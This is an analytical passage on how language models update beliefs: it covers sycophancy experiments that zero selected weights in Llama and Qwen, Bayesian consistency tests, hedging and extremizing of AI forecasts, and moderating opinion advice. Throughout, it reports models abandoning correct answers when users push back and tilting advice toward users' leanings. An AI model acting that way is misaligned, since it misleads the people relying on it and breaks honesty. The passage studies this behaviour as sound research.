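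### What removing sycophancy costs

If sycophancy and the use of evidence share a mechanism, reducing one may reduce the other. The two moved together across the models that Shapira and colleagues tested. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so in resisting users, Opus 5 also resisted useful corrections.

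A confident model will resist every source, so comparing models isn't enough to tell evidence use from sycophancy. The researchers therefore also compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy, such as an instruction not to be overly agreeable. These measures reduced the influence of both credible sources and users, and the two reductions had a correlation of about 0.9.

They then edited two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Using 512 examples of sycophancy per model, they estimated how much each weight contributed to the sycophantic answers. Of the several billion weights in each model, they excluded those that mattered for ordinary answers and set the top 1,000 of the rest to zero. On new questions, the share of answers that changed under a user's influence fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. General abilities changed little, and zeroing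 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect.

The intervention also weakened useful updating, although the examples used to choose the weights included no outside sources. The table shows the average shift in log-odds toward the claimed answer.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
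| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The intervention reduced Qwen's response to users' mistakes by 42% and its response to reliable corrections by 25%, which might be an acceptable tradeoff. For Llama, the reductions were 35% and 53%, so the intervention weakened the useful response more than the harmful one.

Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. Between 30% and 39% of the selected weights were the same as before, compared with about 1% when they selected weights for recalling facts. Evidence use and sycophancy therefore rely on some of the same weights but not all, so a more selective intervention may be possible. The original intervention had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on approval of users' personal conduct, which suggests that these forms of sycophancy work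 differently.

Instructions can also reduce accuracy. Telling Llama to consider whether the user's claims were correct reduced the share of changed answers from 57% to 22%, but its accuracy on a standard test of academic knowledge fell from 57% to 36%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

### Whether a model's own prior is a fair benchmark

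BASIL's measure of error assumes that a model's prior and likelihoods are good enough to show what it should conclude. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' updates are consistent with their priors and likelihoods when there is no user to please. The models had only been pretrained, so approval training could not have affected the results.

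Imran and colleagues compared each change in a model's log-odds between two competing hypotheses with the change that the model's own likelihoods required. They calculated both from the probabilities that the model assigned to words. Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between the two was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters, and it generally rose with model size.

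But every model under-updated. In the ten models reported in detail, the typical change was only 30–48% of what the model's own likelihoods required, and the models moved in the wrong direction in 24–36% of cases. A model at the top of that 30–48% range would move from 0.30 to only about 0.50 in Case A. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect it is partly because the evidence was much less probable as text than the hypotheses.

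Flat responses to evidence can therefore arise before any approval training, so the low slopes that Guo and colleagues found need not be hedging. The correlation can't detect hedging or a constant bonus for agreement, because an agent that halved every update, or added the same amount to each, would still have a correlation of 1.

Atwell and colleagues' results also suggest caution. The models' final probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by 20 to 45 percentage points even with no opinion in the prompt, and adding the user's opinion changed that error by at most 6 points. When the researchers asked a model how many times out of ten it would call a claim true, instead of asking for a percentage, its average error with no opinion in the prompt rose from 0.31 to 0.43.

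A model's own prior is therefore a fair standard for judging whether its answers are consistent with each other, but a poor substitute for what the model honestly believes. Stating the source's accuracy in the prompt makes it unnecessary to ask for likelihoods, but only if the model understands and accepts the statement. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted, not as a description of how models work.

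### Repeated claims in a conversation

If a user repeats a claim during a conversation without adding new evidence, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no effect. A model that treated each repetition as new evidence would drift toward the user's claim. If every repetition added 0.44 to the log-odds, the average shift for the malicious source, five of them would raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.79, and more would bring it close to certainty. A model with an agreement weight would also drift if it averaged its latest reply with the user's figure each time, but its reply would never pass that figure.

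Shapira and colleagues tested the first step of such an exchange by challenging models after they had answered. When a user insisted on a different option without giving a reason, Llama 3.1 changed 85% of its answers, compared with 57% when the user's view came with the original question. For Qwen 2.5 the figures were 38% and 51%, so a challenge after the answer doesn't always change more answers. The wording of the two tests also differed.

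Users' claims to have a reason had the largest effect in Llama and nearly the largest in Qwen. Such claims, such as that the wording of the question ruled out the other options, changed 90% of Llama's answers and 72% of Qwen's. A remark about the wording adds little evidence, because the question is already in the model's prompt.

To test whether a model keeps shifting its answer, an experimenter would have to challenge it over many turns rather than once, repeating the same claim in some conversations and supplying new, independent evidence at each turn in others. An honest model would keep shifting its answer only in the conversations with new evidence.

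## Forecasts and opinions that stay near the middle

When claims later prove true or false, the outcomes can show whether a model's probabilities were too cautious. Comparing its replies to different prompts shows only how it responds to evidence and to users. Suppose the engineer's beliefs are well calibrated, but he divides their log-odds by 1.5 before reporting, as under the geometric mixture with λ = 0.5. He then says 70% when he believes 78%, so 78% of the bearings he puts at 70% prove worn. Below 50%, his reports are too high, and only 22% of the bearings he puts at 30% prove worn.

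Only a long record can show whether a forecaster stays too close to the middle. Among 100 claims given a 70% chance, the share that comes true has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so an eight-point gap between that share and 70% could still be luck.

Even a long record of forecasts can show under-confidence without showing its cause. An engineer who gives the vibration reading too little weight and sincerely believes 0.652 leaves the same record as one who believes 0.72 and hedges. Imran and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained also gave evidence too little weight. Researchers who study AI forecasting often call both patterns hedging. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that language models hedge toward one half, for instance giving 0.6 to an event whose true probability is 0.85. They think training on human ratings is the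 likely cause, although the evidence on raters suggests that raters slightly dislike expressions of doubt.

Two forecasts by OpenAI's o3 model show how hard it is to recognize hedging in a single answer. In the first, o3 considered whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, and lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. In the second, it gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had estimated that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% looks like honest uncertainty.

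### Why averages are too cautious

Baron and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a group's average forecast can be too cautious even if every member is honest and well calibrated. Suppose three engineers each start with a 0.50 probability that a bearing is worn, and each takes an independent reading that is three times as likely if the bearing is worn as if it is sound. Each honestly reports 0.75, so the average is 0.75. But the three readings together multiply the odds by 27, so someone who had seen them all would put the probability at 0.96. If the engineers had all looked at the same reading, 0.75 would be correct.

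Averaging also pulls forecasts toward the middle, because errors near either end of the scale have more room in that direction. If nine people say 0.99 and a tenth person mistakenly says 0.50, the mean falls to 0.94 while the median stays at 0.99. In surveys that Alur and colleagues used for comparison, the general public's mean forecasts had a Brier score of 0.159 and its median forecasts 0.145. For "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, the two scores were much closer, at 0.112 and 0.111.

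A researcher can distinguish averaging from hedging by checking each member's forecasts separately. If the claims that each member puts at 75% come true 75% of the time, but the claims that the group puts at 75% come true more often, averaging has made the group's forecasts too moderate.

An average forecast may also be near one half because the individual forecasts disagree. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) describes five runs of a forecasting system on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The average was 0.57. One run's forecast was 0.28, based on its inference that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update. The other four averaged 0.64. The site did not display the name in time, so moving the average further from one half would have made it less accurate.

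### Multiplying the log-odds

*Extremizing* moves a probability away from one half by multiplying its log-odds by a factor α greater than 1. *Platt scaling* is a more general correction that can also add a constant, c:

log-odds(corrected) = α log-odds(r) + c.

Forecasters usually choose α and c to fit past outcomes. With c = 0, the formula exactly reverses the geometric mixture when α = 1 + λ. In Case A, the engineer's hedged report is 0.652, and multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 restores the engineer's belief of 0.72.

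A reader who doesn't know the right factor might use a standard one. Alur and colleagues use the square root of 3, about 1.73, from work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts. This factor turns 0.652 into 0.748, which is nearly three percentage points too high but still closer to 0.72 than the uncorrected report. The same factor adds error if the engineer wasn't hedging, and more error if he was already exaggerating to please the technician.

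| Engineer's report (belief 0.72) | Factor that would restore 0.72 | Report after multiplying by √3 | Change in expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, 0.652 | 1.5 | 0.748 | −0.004 |
| Honest, 0.72 | 1 | 0.837 | +0.014 |
| Sycophantic, 0.797 | 0.69 | 0.914 | +0.032 |

For a group, the right factor depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps. It is 3 for the three engineers with separate readings and 1 for the three who shared a reading. Multiplying the log-odds is enough for these engineers only because their prior is one half. Suppose two engineers start from the prior in Case A, 0.30, and take independent readings that each have a likelihood ratio of 6. Both report 0.72. Doubling the log-odds gives 0.87, but the correct probability given both readings is 0.94. Doubling counts the low prior twice, and adding a constant c = 0.85 to the doubled log-odds corrects for this.

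When pieces of evidence overlap, the best factor may be below 1. In one of Murphy's experiments, a language model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. Murphy converted the ratings into log-likelihood ratios and added them up. On 80 questions, every version of this method worked best when he multiplied the total by 0.35 or less. This could be because the method counted related articles as independent evidence, but poor ratings could also explain it.

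### Conflicting results from AI forecasters

Alur and colleagues found that extremizing helped. Their system runs a language model ten times on each question, and each run does its own news search. They tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events. The plain average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremizing with a factor of √3 lowered it to 0.1076.

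The full system also scored 0.1076, but some of that gain may come from its supervising agent, which researches disagreements among the ten runs before the scaling step. A cleaner test left out the supervisor, averaged the log-odds of the ten forecasts and multiplied the result by √3. It scored 0.1085, so most of the improvement remained, although this test also changed the kind of average.

The best factor varied with the questions and the forecasters. Scaling fitted to a different set of forecasting questions scored 0.1104 on these 498, which was better than no correction but worse than using a factor of √3. Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, for which the best factor in hindsight was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. The superforecasters had no approval training, so at least part of the caution in group forecasts must have another cause.

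*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, found the opposite. It used GPT-5.1 with web search on 243 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on data series such as share prices, giving the two groups equal weight. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and the researchers did not report whether the change was statistically significant. Averaging ten runs improved the score to 0.1417. Pulling the log-odds toward zero, or toward the average for a group of related questions, also helped slightly in three of the four versions tested.

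The scaling also made forecasts less consistent. For each question, the researchers had the model separately forecast the opposite event, and the two probabilities should add up to 1. The average squared deviation from 1 rose by 61% after scaling. Random error produces such deviations, and multiplying the log-odds can enlarge them. If a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.50 to its negation, the total is 1.20. Scaling raises the first figure to 0.81 and leaves the second unchanged, so the total rises to 1.31. Hedging toward one half would not produce such a deviation, because it moves a claim and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions.

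Murphy's results fall between the two studies. He tested Platt scaling on ForecastBench questions and found no clear overall benefit for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 showed small gains, which were about twice as large when the prompt did not include the market's estimate.

### Whether models are more cautious than markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared models' forecasts with such prices on a sample of 100 events, each of which could include several contracts. The prompts contained the market prices and recent news. For contracts that eventually paid out, most models gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 1, even when the market was almost certain.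 GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the prices, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave slightly higher probabilities than the market when prices were between 0.5 and 0.6.

This comparison can't show that the models' forecasts were too cautious, because it leaves out the contracts that didn't pay out. Suppose a market prices ten contracts at 0.90, a model gives each of them 0.80, and eight pay out. The model's forecasts look too cautious on each of those eight, but they are perfectly calibrated over all ten and have a better Brier score than the market's prices, 0.16 against 0.17.

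The full results suggest something like this may have happened. Yang and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, on 1,367 events. The error was between 0.041 and 0.067 for the five models they feature and 0.069 for the market. Calibration error doesn't measure the direction of the gap, so the models could have been too cautious on some contracts. But a forecaster who is less extreme than the market is not necessarily hedging.

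### What could reconcile the results

Much of the conflict between the two ForecastBench studies may arise because Alur and colleagues scaled averages of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues started from a score of 0.1517 for single runs. Suppose claims of a certain kind come true 72% of the time, and a model forecasts 0.50 in half of its runs and 0.80 in the other half. The table shows how far each forecast's expected Brier loss exceeds the lowest possible.

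| Forecast | Before scaling | After multiplying by √3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single run (0.50 or 0.80) | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| Average of many runs (0.65) | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The same factor improves the average forecast but makes single runs worse. Averaging removes most of the random error and leaves a forecast that is too close to one half, which scaling can correct. Scaling a single run also enlarges its random error. Applying the factor to the ten-run averages of Yuan and colleagues would test this explanation directly. The number of runs may not be the whole explanation, because their study also used a newer model and other questions, and they warned the model in the prompt that the scoring would penalize overconfidence.

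The share of ForecastBench questions that have resolved "yes" also varies by type, according to Murphy's list. It was 99% for questions about whether a swimming world record would stand, 42% for questions based on an American economic database, and 1% for questions about whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%.

A model that forecasts 0.90 for the swimming records is too cautious, and a factor of √3 improves its forecast by raising it to 0.98. If the same model forecasts 0.60 for economic questions that resolve "yes" 42% of the time, its forecasts are already too high, and the factor raises them to 0.67. Those questions need a negative constant rather than a larger factor. Murphy also tried a version of Platt scaling with a separate constant for each source of questions, which produced slightly larger gains than ordinary scaling for Kimi K2.5.

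Extremizing can therefore look useful on a benchmark with many near-certain questions and harmful on one with many toss-ups. Where models are overconfident, as on the exam questions in the study by Wang and colleagues, an extremizing factor above 1 would usually make their stated confidence worse.

Some of the caution may come from the software around a model. Murphy's system changes any submitted probability above 0.98 to 0.98 and any below 0.02 to 0.02, which makes forecasts for near-certain events slightly too cautious regardless of the model's own estimate.

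### Opinions without an outcome

Outcomes can settle some of the factual claims behind a position on rent control or the death penalty, but not the position itself. Researchers can still measure whether an adviser's position depends on the user's leaning, and whether the advice changes what the user thinks or does. In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, the AI advice was measurably sycophantic, yet it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings.

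Advice can have both properties if it leans toward the user's position but is less extreme. Suppose two people place themselves at 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, their leanings provide no evidence, and each moves halfway toward the advice they receive.

| Advice to the two users | Where they end up | Gap between them (60 at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 35 and 65 | 30 |
| 40 and 60 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
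| 10 and 90 | 15 and 85 | 70 |

The advice in the second row is sycophantic, because each user gets a position ten points closer to their own than the 50 that both would otherwise receive. It still brings them closer together, though less than identical advice would. In general, suppose the advice to a user at u is 50 + s(u − 50), and the user moves a fraction k of the way toward it. The user's distance from 50 is then multiplied by

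1 − k(1 − s).

If both sides get identical advice, s = 0. Advice with any s above 0 is sycophantic, but it pushes users outward only if s is greater than 1. In the second row s is 1/3, and in the third it is 4/3. A test that only compares the advice given to opposite sides would detect sycophancy in both rows but would not show which one draws people together.

A moderate reply can therefore make a user's view less moderate. For example, a reply of 60 moves a user who starts at 50 away from the middle. A one-sided reply can do the opposite. If a user at 80 reads a strong case for a position of 20 and moves a third of the way toward it, she ends up at 60. So asking chatbots for their positions on policy questions shows where their replies lie, but not how those replies affect readers.

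To measure the effect, researchers need each person's position before and after the conversation, and a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot. People who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time because their answers vary. Without the comparison group, a researcher could mistake this change for the chatbot's influence.

Moderating a forecast or opinion doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The middle of a scale depends on its endpoints. If a survey offers tax increases of 0 to 10 percentage points, the middle is 5, and if it offers 0 to 20, the middle is 10, even though the evidence about taxes is the same. The median opinion also depends on whom the survey includes. A base rate can justify moving a forecast toward it because it measures how often similar claims came true, but a median opinion reflects only what people currently think.

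When a question has an answer, moving toward the centre makes some people's forecasts more accurate and others' less accurate. Suppose half the staff at the engineer's plant are certain that the bearing in Case A is worn and the other half that it is sound, so their average probability of wear is 0.50. The evidence supports 0.72. A chatbot that brought everyone to 0.50 would reduce the expected Brier loss of a colleague who was certain of wear from 0.28 to 0.25, but raise the engineer's from 0.20 to 0.25.
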